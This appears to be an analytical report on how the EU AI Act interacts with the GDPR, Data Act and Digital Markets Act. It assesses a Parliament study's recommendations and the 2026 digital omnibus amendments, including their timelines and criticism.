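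Graux and colleagues say legitimate interests is the GDPR legal basis most often invoked for AI. Citing Hacker, they say the AI Act changes the balancing test this basis requires, for two reasons. The Act requires risk assessment, traceability and other safeguards, so a controller must now do more to justify its processing. It also bans some practices and subjects others to a conformity assessment, so it may block a project that would pass the GDPR's test. National data protection authorities already differ in how strictly they apply that test, and Graux and colleagues expect the added AI duties to widen the differences.

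The study's annex labels this an inconsistency, but its main text correctly describes it as an indirect effect, because neither law requires anything that the other forbids. For example, Article 5 of the AI Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer without such a reason cannot use the software, even if it believes its interests outweigh those of its staff.

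The AI Act also has a limited effect on the balancing test. A hiring system can meet every requirement of the Act and still fail the test if the firm trained it on social media profiles whose owners never expected this use. A breach of the Act weakens the firm's case only if it affects the applicants. A lack of human oversight affects them, but late registration in the EU database of high-risk systems hardly does. For the many AI systems that are not high-risk, the Act adds few duties that could influence the balance.

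The study proposes joint guidance on how compliance with the AI Act counts in the balancing test. The Commission's data omnibus instead proposed a new GDPR article confirming that legitimate interests can justify developing and operating AI, subject to safeguards such as data minimisation and opt-outs, according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* judges that this provision, Article 88c, would have clarified the law without transforming it, and reports that it was rejected in the negotiations. Without it, controllers must continue to apply the existing test case by case.

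The remaining inconsistency in the annex concerns enforcement. Under the GDPR, one lead authority usually handles a cross-border case, while the AI Act divides supervision between national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office. The hiring firm could therefore face parallel investigations into the same software and receive different orders. To prevent this, the study recommends joint procedures.

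### Personal data in model weights and logs

Articles 15 to 22 GDPR give people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, and to object to its use. A company can find and delete a person's record in an ordinary database, but a trained model has no such record. Training slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, with each example. One person's data may influence many weights, each of which also reflects many other people's data.

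A company can delete a person's data from its training set, but this does not change a model it has already trained. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which can be very expensive for a single request. A filter that stops the model from mentioning the person is cheaper, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Correcting a date of birth or address is also hard, because no single value in the model holds it.

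Graux and colleagues therefore call this an implementation problem, because the GDPR already grants the rights but companies lack a workable method. But some of the difficulty is legal. They also note that it is not always clear whether large language models trained on personal data can comply with the GDPR's principles at all.

The study treats logs as part of the same problem. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep these logs. The logs may include users' prompts, which can contain personal data. According to the study, companies cannot selectively erase such prompts without compromising the system's integrity. But unlike weights, logs consist of separate entries, so a company can usually find and delete one, though it may need that entry as evidence of how the system behaved.

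The GDPR and the AI Act both contain rules on the conflict between erasing data and keeping logs that the study does not discuss. Under Article 17(3)(b) GDPR, the right to erasure does not apply where a controller needs the data to comply with a legal obligation. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Each provision makes an exception for other legal requirements, but neither settles which takes precedence, so guidance would help. Once the logging duties apply, a company that keeps a log for the required period will still have a reasonable answer to an erasure request, but it has no comparable answer for model weights.

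The study recommends joint guidance from the Board and the AI Office, with technical standards where feasible. The guidance could, for instance, let a company use a filter instead of erasing a person's data until it next retrains the model. That would give companies a practical rule, but a filter doesn't erase the data, and a court could find it insufficient.

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė report that the data omnibus would also let controllers refuse or charge for access requests that serve purposes other than data protection, and would allow training datasets to contain some residual sensitive data. The first change could reduce the number of requests, and the second would reduce the legal risk to companies that collect sensitive data unintentionally. Neither change would clarify how a company can remove a person's data from a model.

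### Why a sandbox does not suspend the GDPR

The GDPR still applies in regulatory sandboxes, the AI Act's supervised trials, so people whose data a company uses in a trial keep their usual rights. A leak during a trial harms them as much as a leak outside one.

Article 59 of the AI Act lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for other purposes if they meet a list of conditions. One is that they must be developing a system in the public interest, in areas such as health, energy, transport or public administration. Commercial recruitment software would not normally qualify, so the hiring firm would gain little from this rule.

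Even in health, the position may vary between countries. Recital 140 of the AI Act refers to the "substantial public interest" exception in Article 9(2)(g) GDPR. Graux and colleagues expect some national authorities to accept this exception for a trial with health data and others to insist on explicit consent from every patient. A trial that is lawful in one country's sandbox could then be impossible in another's. The study gives no case in which this has happened.

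The study's discussion of the GDPR leaves out one benefit of sandboxes. Under the 2024 wording of Article 57(12), participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith do not face administrative fines for breaching the AI Act. The same protection covers breaches of other laws, including the GDPR, if the authority responsible for the law in question actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance. Participants must still comply with the GDPR and are still liable for damage, but a company that involves the data protection authority early is less likely to be fined.

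The study recommends making sandbox practice common across the EU and clarifying the legal bases. The AI omnibus partly addresses the first recommendation. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, each member state must have a national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, and the AI Office may set up one at EU level, with priority access for smaller companies. An EU sandbox could offer one set of procedures for a cross-border trial, but it would not by itself stop national data protection authorities from interpreting the GDPR differently.

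### Farm data, model weights and the Data Act

The study illustrates the Data Act with an AI-enabled farm machine whose software makes predictions from sensor data. The farmer can obtain the sensor data readily available to the manufacturer and have it shared with another company, such as a rival maker of farming software. Graux and colleagues write that under the AI Act, the manufacturer must ensure that the predictive software is robust, accurate and traceable.

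These AI Act duties apply only if the software is high-risk, and the example does not show that it is. The AI omnibus has made this less likely. Under recital 7, software that only optimises performance is not a safety component, so a program that predicts the best time to harvest would normally not be high-risk. A program that stops the machine when a person is in its path would serve a safety function, but according to the European Parliament's summary, AI in machinery now has to comply only with machinery safety rules, which must ensure an equivalent level of protection.

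The study identifies a gap in data quality because the Data Act gives the farmer access to the data without guaranteeing that they are accurate, error-free or representative of other farms. If the rival wants to train a high-risk system on them, it must itself meet the quality requirements in Article 10 of the AI Act. This is reasonable because correct data from one dry field can still be a poor basis for predicting harvests elsewhere, and only the rival knows what its system will be used for. The guidance and technical standards that the study recommends could still help by making the origin and format of the data clear.

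The farmer's right does not normally cover the model's weights. Recital 15 of the Data Act excludes information that a company derives from the raw data through its own investment, and the study puts weights in this category. Prompts that the farmer types into the machine are covered only if the manufacturer keeps them in retrievable form.

A possible exception arises when a customer switches to another cloud provider. The Data Act requires the old provider to let the customer take along its *exportable data*, which include data that the customer and the service generated together, or "co-generated data". Suppose that a farmers' cooperative uses a cloud service to adapt a general model to its own harvest records. Graux and colleagues think that the resulting weights could be exportable if three conditions are met:

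- The weights count as co-generated data.
- They are not protected as trade secrets or intellectual property.
- The cooperative's contract allows it to use the model outside the original cloud.

The cloud provider can usually claim protection for the general model. The cooperative has a better case for the small set of additional weights that some methods of adaptation produce, but these are of little use without the general model. The exception may therefore reduce dependence on one provider less than it first appears to. The study recommends clarifying users' rights to training data, prompts and weights, but finds no reason to extend them for now.

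Switching providers can also interrupt the records that the AI Act requires. The Data Act ensures that customers can move their data, but not that logs and technical documentation remain complete and usable with the new provider. The study recommends standards to preserve them.

Companies may also receive two requests for the same dataset. A public body can demand it under the Data Act because of an exceptional need, with strict limits on reuse. A market surveillance authority can demand it under the AI Act to check a system. Neither law determines which request takes priority. According to Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, the data omnibus would reduce this overlap by limiting Data Act requests to public emergencies.

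### AI services under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA's duties apply only to designated gatekeepers. When Graux and colleagues finished their study in September 2025, the Commission had not designated any AI service as a core platform service. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were gatekeepers, but for other services.

Article 2 of the DMA lists ten categories of core platform service. AI is not one of them, so an AI service must fit an existing category to be covered. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The service must have reached these user numbers in each of the last three financial years, which chatbots that became popular in 2023 could hardly have done by 2025. The Commission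 can also designate a company below the thresholds, but only after a market investigation.

Graux and colleagues consider several categories suitable:

- **Virtual assistants.** The DMA defines these as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that only writes text would not obviously qualify, but one that books a hotel through another company's website could.
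- **Cloud computing services.** These could cover access to AI models through a cloud platform, such as OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure.
- **Search engines, browsers and operating systems.** AI can be a component of these, as Gemini is in Google Search.

Chips and other hardware fit none of the DMA's service categories. AI built into a designated service, however, may not need a separate designation. Google Search is already designated, so the duties that apply to it should also cover the answers Gemini writes there. The study's statement that the DMA cannot readily be applied to any AI provider is therefore too broad.

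A newly designated gatekeeper has six months to comply. For an AI assistant, the main consequences would be these:

| DMA provision | Consequence for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Article 5(2) | The company may not combine users' personal data from the assistant with data from its other services without consent |
| Article 5(8) | It may not require users to sign up for another of its core platform services |
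| Article 6(2) | It may not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them |
| Article 6(5) | It may not rank its own products above those of rivals |
| Article 6(6) and (7) | It must let users switch to other services, and in certain cases make the assistant work with them |
| Article 6(9) and (10) | It must give users and business customers access to the data they generate |

The study suggests that Article 6 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) could stop AI providers from training on customers' inputs, but Article 6(2) only bans gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with them. It protects a travel agency whose confidential prompts help the gatekeeper build a competing travel service. A private user whose holiday plans end up in the training data would have to rely on the GDPR and on Article 5(2) of the DMA.

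The study's annex labels the relationship between the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as both an overlap and a gap, because a company may fall under both laws or only one. This is because the laws have different aims. Hiring software from a small firm with no market power can discriminate, while a dominant AI assistant can exclude rivals even if it isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The study proposes that the Commission use its power to specify the duties in Article 6 of the DMA to align them with the AI Act. However, that power is meant to serve fair competition, so it is a poor tool for enforcing requirements on safety or fundamental rights.

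The list included no AI services as of September 2025, but they could be designated later. The Commission updates its online list of gatekeepers as it designates new services, so companies can check there whether a particular assistant or cloud service now falls under the DMA.

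## The study's recommendations and the digital omnibus

Graux and colleagues see three general problems behind the separate points of friction. EU digital law is burdensome, because finding out which duties apply to an AI system takes specialist knowledge that many companies cannot reasonably obtain. It is fragmented, because one system usually falls under several laws and regulators, whose interpretations may differ between countries and sectors. It also lacks a shared set of basic principles for the digital market.

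The evidence is strongest for fragmentation, since anyone can check in the legal texts which authorities have powers over an AI system. Whether the law is too burdensome depends on costs, which the study does not measure.

### Supervision and the AI Office

A city council could face questions about its recruitment software from the market surveillance authority under the AI Act, the data protection authority under the GDPR and, if applicants complain of discrimination, the national equality body. Other organisations also deal with authorities under the Data Act, the DSA or NIS2, and many of these authorities have EU-level counterparts. The study warns that authorities with different priorities may contradict each other. One likely area of conflict is data quality in high-risk systems, on which both the European Data Protection Board and the AI Office could publish guidance.

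The AI Office has no legal personality and depends on the Commission for its strategy, management and staff. The 2024 Act guaranteed resources for national authorities but not for the AI Office, which must also compete with AI companies for experts. Many of its powers are optional, so it is hard to predict how it will act. For example, it may draft model contract terms for providers and their suppliers, but it is not required to. Much of this criticism comes from a 2025 paper by Novelli and colleagues, which the study cites repeatedly.

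Graux and colleagues suggest that the AI Office publish a list of the optional tasks it intends to carry out and sign cooperation agreements with bodies such as the Board and ENISA. They also want the Office's funding reviewed before the Commission evaluates the Office, which it must do by 2 August 2028. In the long term, the Office could become a more independent agency, but this would not reduce the number of authorities a company has to deal with.

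The AI omnibus has since given the AI Office more work and more power. The 2024 Act already let it supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75, it is the only AI Act supervisor for most such systems, even if the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. The same applies to AI systems in very large platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect offices, impose fines and make a company's commitments binding. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

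A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model therefore has one supervisor under the AI Act instead of one in each member state. It must still answer to data protection authorities under the GDPR. The AI Office has not gained legal personality. Its new right to "adequate resources" applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the European Union has not promised a specific sum.

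### Proposals for the short and medium term

The study groups its recommendations by how much of the law they would change. In the short term, regulators would coordinate their enforcement and issue joint guidance and templates without new legislation. The medium-term proposals need limited amendments, and the long-term ones would redesign EU digital law over perhaps 20 years.

Graux and colleagues stress that all of these recommendations are reflections, not calls for immediate action, because the AI Act did not yet fully apply. For the same reason, they found the medium-term recommendations especially hard to make.

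One medium-term proposal is to simplify the classification of high-risk systems. At present, Annex I and Annex III each have their own test, and national authorities may apply them differently. The study recommends a simpler and more general method but does not specify one.

A second proposal would lighten the duties of deployers, since each must now do its own compliance work even if hundreds of them use the same system in the same way. The study suggests borrowing the *block exemption* from competition law. This exempts certain categories of agreements between companies from a general ban if the agreements meet published conditions, so companies need not justify each one separately.

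For recruitment software, the conditions could be that a trained employee reviews every rejection and that the employer compares the results for men and women each year. A council that met these conditions would be exempt from some of its duties as a deployer. The exemption would save the most work where the risks are the same everywhere. But software that treats applicants fairly in one city may treat them less fairly in another, where applicants have different schooling and careers. A block exemption would therefore need some local check.

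The study also suggests linking or merging the DMA's category of gatekeepers with the AI Act's category of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It argues that both face stricter rules because they pass a "market threshold", expressed as turnover in one law and as computing power in the other. This is the weakest of the proposals, because computing power does not measure market position, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could run a harmless model. If a small laboratory with few customers trained a dangerous model, a shared category would either leave it out or impose competition rules on it even though it has no market power.

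The study's doubts about the thresholds themselves are more convincing. Developers such as China's DeepSeek report much lower training costs, so a limit based on computing power may miss capable models. The study mentions an alternative similar to financial supervision, where regulators also look at how many other firms depend on a bank.

Finally, the study considers exemptions for particular sectors, modelled on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets cybersecurity rules for financial firms and partly replaces NIS2 for them. Deployers in other highly regulated industries could likewise follow their sector's rules instead of parts of the AI Act. Smaller proposals include clearer duties where one AI system is built from several others, and a body that could approve ways of complying that depart from official guidance.

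### Digital law without a separate AI Act

In the long-term model, the EU would first agree on common principles for digital regulation, on matters such as fundamental rights, competition, innovation and digital sovereignty. These could be set out in a general digital act or, more realistically, a declaration. Broad laws would then apply the principles to whole policy areas, such as competition or product compliance, whatever the technology. There would be no separate AI Act or Data Act, just as there is no Cloud Computing Act today.

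Each member state would ideally have one digital regulator with specialised chambers. It would refer important questions to the EU level, where a single opinion would override conflicting national ones. Companies could obtain an EU certificate giving them limited protection against claims of non-compliance. As first steps, the study mentions revising competition law and simplifying legal roles, so that a company would no longer have to work out whether it is a provider, a controller, a data holder and also an essential entity.

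The study calls this approach naïve in the short or even medium term and uses it mainly as a benchmark. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the same chapter's argument that AI may need its own law because AI systems can act in ways that nobody foresaw, and because several systems together can create greater risks than each would alone. If these features strain general laws today, they would also strain the new ones. The study does not explain which of the broad laws would require a developer to test a powerful model before release.

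A single regulator would also raise a legal difficulty. The EU treaties require independent authorities to supervise data protection, so the chamber responsible for it would have to be free from instructions by the rest of the organisation. Closer cooperation between existing regulators, for which the study cites Dutch and British examples, would avoid this problem, but companies would still have to deal with several authorities.

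### How the AI omnibus became law

The dispute over the AI Act's timetable became public before the study appeared. In an open letter in July 2025, 45 European companies asked for a delay. In a letter published by the digital rights network EDRi, civil society groups urged the Commission to defend the Act against pressure for simplification. The Commission was already preparing a digital omnibus, which Graux and colleagues describe in their introduction as forthcoming.

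The Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, three weeks after Parliament published the study. According to Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, the Commission estimated that companies and administrations would save at least €1 billion a year, and about €5 billion in total by 2029, if the package became law by early 2027. The Commission wanted the starting date for the high-risk rules to depend on when standards and guidance were ready.

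Parliament instead wanted clear dates and a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. It adopted this position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had hoped to finish in late April but did not reach a political agreement until 7 May. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to a disagreement over the product laws in Annex I.

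Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products regulated under Annex I, the start date is delayed by a year to 2 August 2028. The fixed dates make planning easier but do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation.

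The delay also has a lasting effect on older systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. If a firm sells the first copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it may keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2024 Act contained a similar rule, but the later starting date gives companies 16 more months to bring Annex III systems to market before the requirements apply.

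### The data omnibus is still a proposal

As of early December 2026, the data omnibus has not become law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as far apart in early October. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the rules on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026) of members of Parliament.

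The Council rejected one of the Commission's most disputed ideas, which was to make whether data count as "personal" depend more on whether the particular organisation holding them could identify the person. Data without names might then be personal for a hospital that holds the key linking them to patients, but not for a software firm without that key. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person.

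Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The use of legitimate interests for AI training is therefore still at issue in the negotiations, although ztfr.eu had earlier reported that the Commission's provision on it had failed.

### Recommendations and outcomes

| Recommendation or measure | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
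|---|---|---|
| Joint templates for impact assessments | The AI Office's template must allow deployers to reuse their DPIA | Adopted in part |
| Simpler high-risk classification | Narrower definition of "safety component", but both tests remain | Adopted in part |
| Clearer duties along the supply chain | Original providers must give more help to companies that take over their role | Adopted in part |
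| Sector exemptions | Machinery moved out of most of the AI Act, and further limits possible for other products | Adopted in part |
| A better-funded, more independent AI Office | More powers and a general promise of resources, but no independence | Adopted in part |
| Less duplication in incident reporting | Single portal in the data omnibus, without AI Act reports | Proposed |
| Closer integration with the GDPR | Rules on AI training in the data omnibus | Proposed |
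| Block exemptions for deployers | None | Not taken up |
| Shared concept for gatekeepers and systemic-risk models | None | Not taken up |
| Common principles and broad laws instead of an AI Act | None | Not taken up |
| Later dates for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Added without the study's asking |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 | Added without the study's asking |

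The digital omnibus makes narrower changes to classification than the study proposed. A program that sends the nearest lift cabin to shorten waiting times is normally not a safety component, because it only improves performance. But under Article 6(1b), it is one if its failure would endanger people, so the provider must still analyse what could go wrong. The list of uses in Annex III is unchanged.

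The supply-chain rule helps a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a general text analyser to rank job applicants. That company becomes the provider. The original provider must now give it technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Breaches can lead to fines. Graux and colleagues had also asked for clarity about who counts as a provider, but the new rule does not clarify this.

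The exemptions in the AI omnibus follow the study's general idea but mainly help manufacturers, whereas Graux and colleagues had deployers in regulated industries in mind. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because the product law already offers equal protection. Both measures reduce duplication, but they put more AI rules into sector laws, which is the opposite of the study's long-term model.

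None of this shows that the study influenced the omnibus. Neither the adopted regulation nor Parliament's resolution of 16 June refers to it. The Commission was already working on its package when the study was finished, and the three weeks between the study's publication and the Commission's proposal would have left little time to use it. In Parliament, the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties led the work. The resolution lists opinions from three other committees, but none from ITRE, which had requested the study. Members may still have read it, but the partial agreement between the study and the omnibus could equally reflect the same complaints that companies and lawyers had raised for years.

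### Criticism from both sides

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the changes too slow, while digital rights groups think they go too far. The two criticisms partly concern different laws.

The argument that the package weakens protection rests mainly on the data omnibus. In their February 2026 study of the Commission's proposals, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė call the GDPR amendments the most far-reaching part. They recommend that Parliament treat measures that only remove duplication differently from those that change people's rights, and they ask for better evidence for each major change. They report arguments from both sides and do not conclude that the whole package lowers protection.

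The proposed limits on access requests made for purposes other than data protection illustrate the dispute. The Commission wants to prevent abuse, but people also use the right of access to hold companies to account. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens employees' data rights. Turki gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A company would also have to guess why someone had made a request, and it has an interest in wrongly concluding that the purpose was not data protection.

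Supporters can reply that the proposal may still change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council has already kept the definition of personal data, and the Irish minister Helen McEntee said its position maintains "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". This answers the objection about the definition but not the one about access requests.

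The main drawback of the AI omnibus for the public is the delay. Until December 2027, job applicants cannot rely on the AI Act's requirements for representative data and human oversight, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The European Union replies that companies would have faced much higher costs without standards to follow. This is a strong argument for some delay, since only one standard had been published by October 2026. The ban on "nudifier" apps improves protection, but it does not help job applicants.

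The AI omnibus also relaxes the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission's proposal would have gone further and replaced the duty with encouragement.

Critics who want more simplification can point out that the omnibus leaves the basic structure intact. A city council must still complete two impact assessments, and a hospital must still report one incident under several laws. Smaller companies gain more. The 2024 Act let only microenterprises simplify parts of their quality management system, and the omnibus extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies. Firms slightly above that size now also get some of the existing relief, such as a simplified form for technical documentation. These changes reduce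 paperwork under the AI Act but do not help a firm find out which other laws apply.

The Commission presents the omnibus as a first stage. It has also started a "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws, which could lead to further amendments. The review addresses much the same question as the study's long-term recommendations. However, the Commission's public consultation for the review closed in March 2026, long before the high-risk rules apply, so companies could only estimate what complying with those rules would cost.
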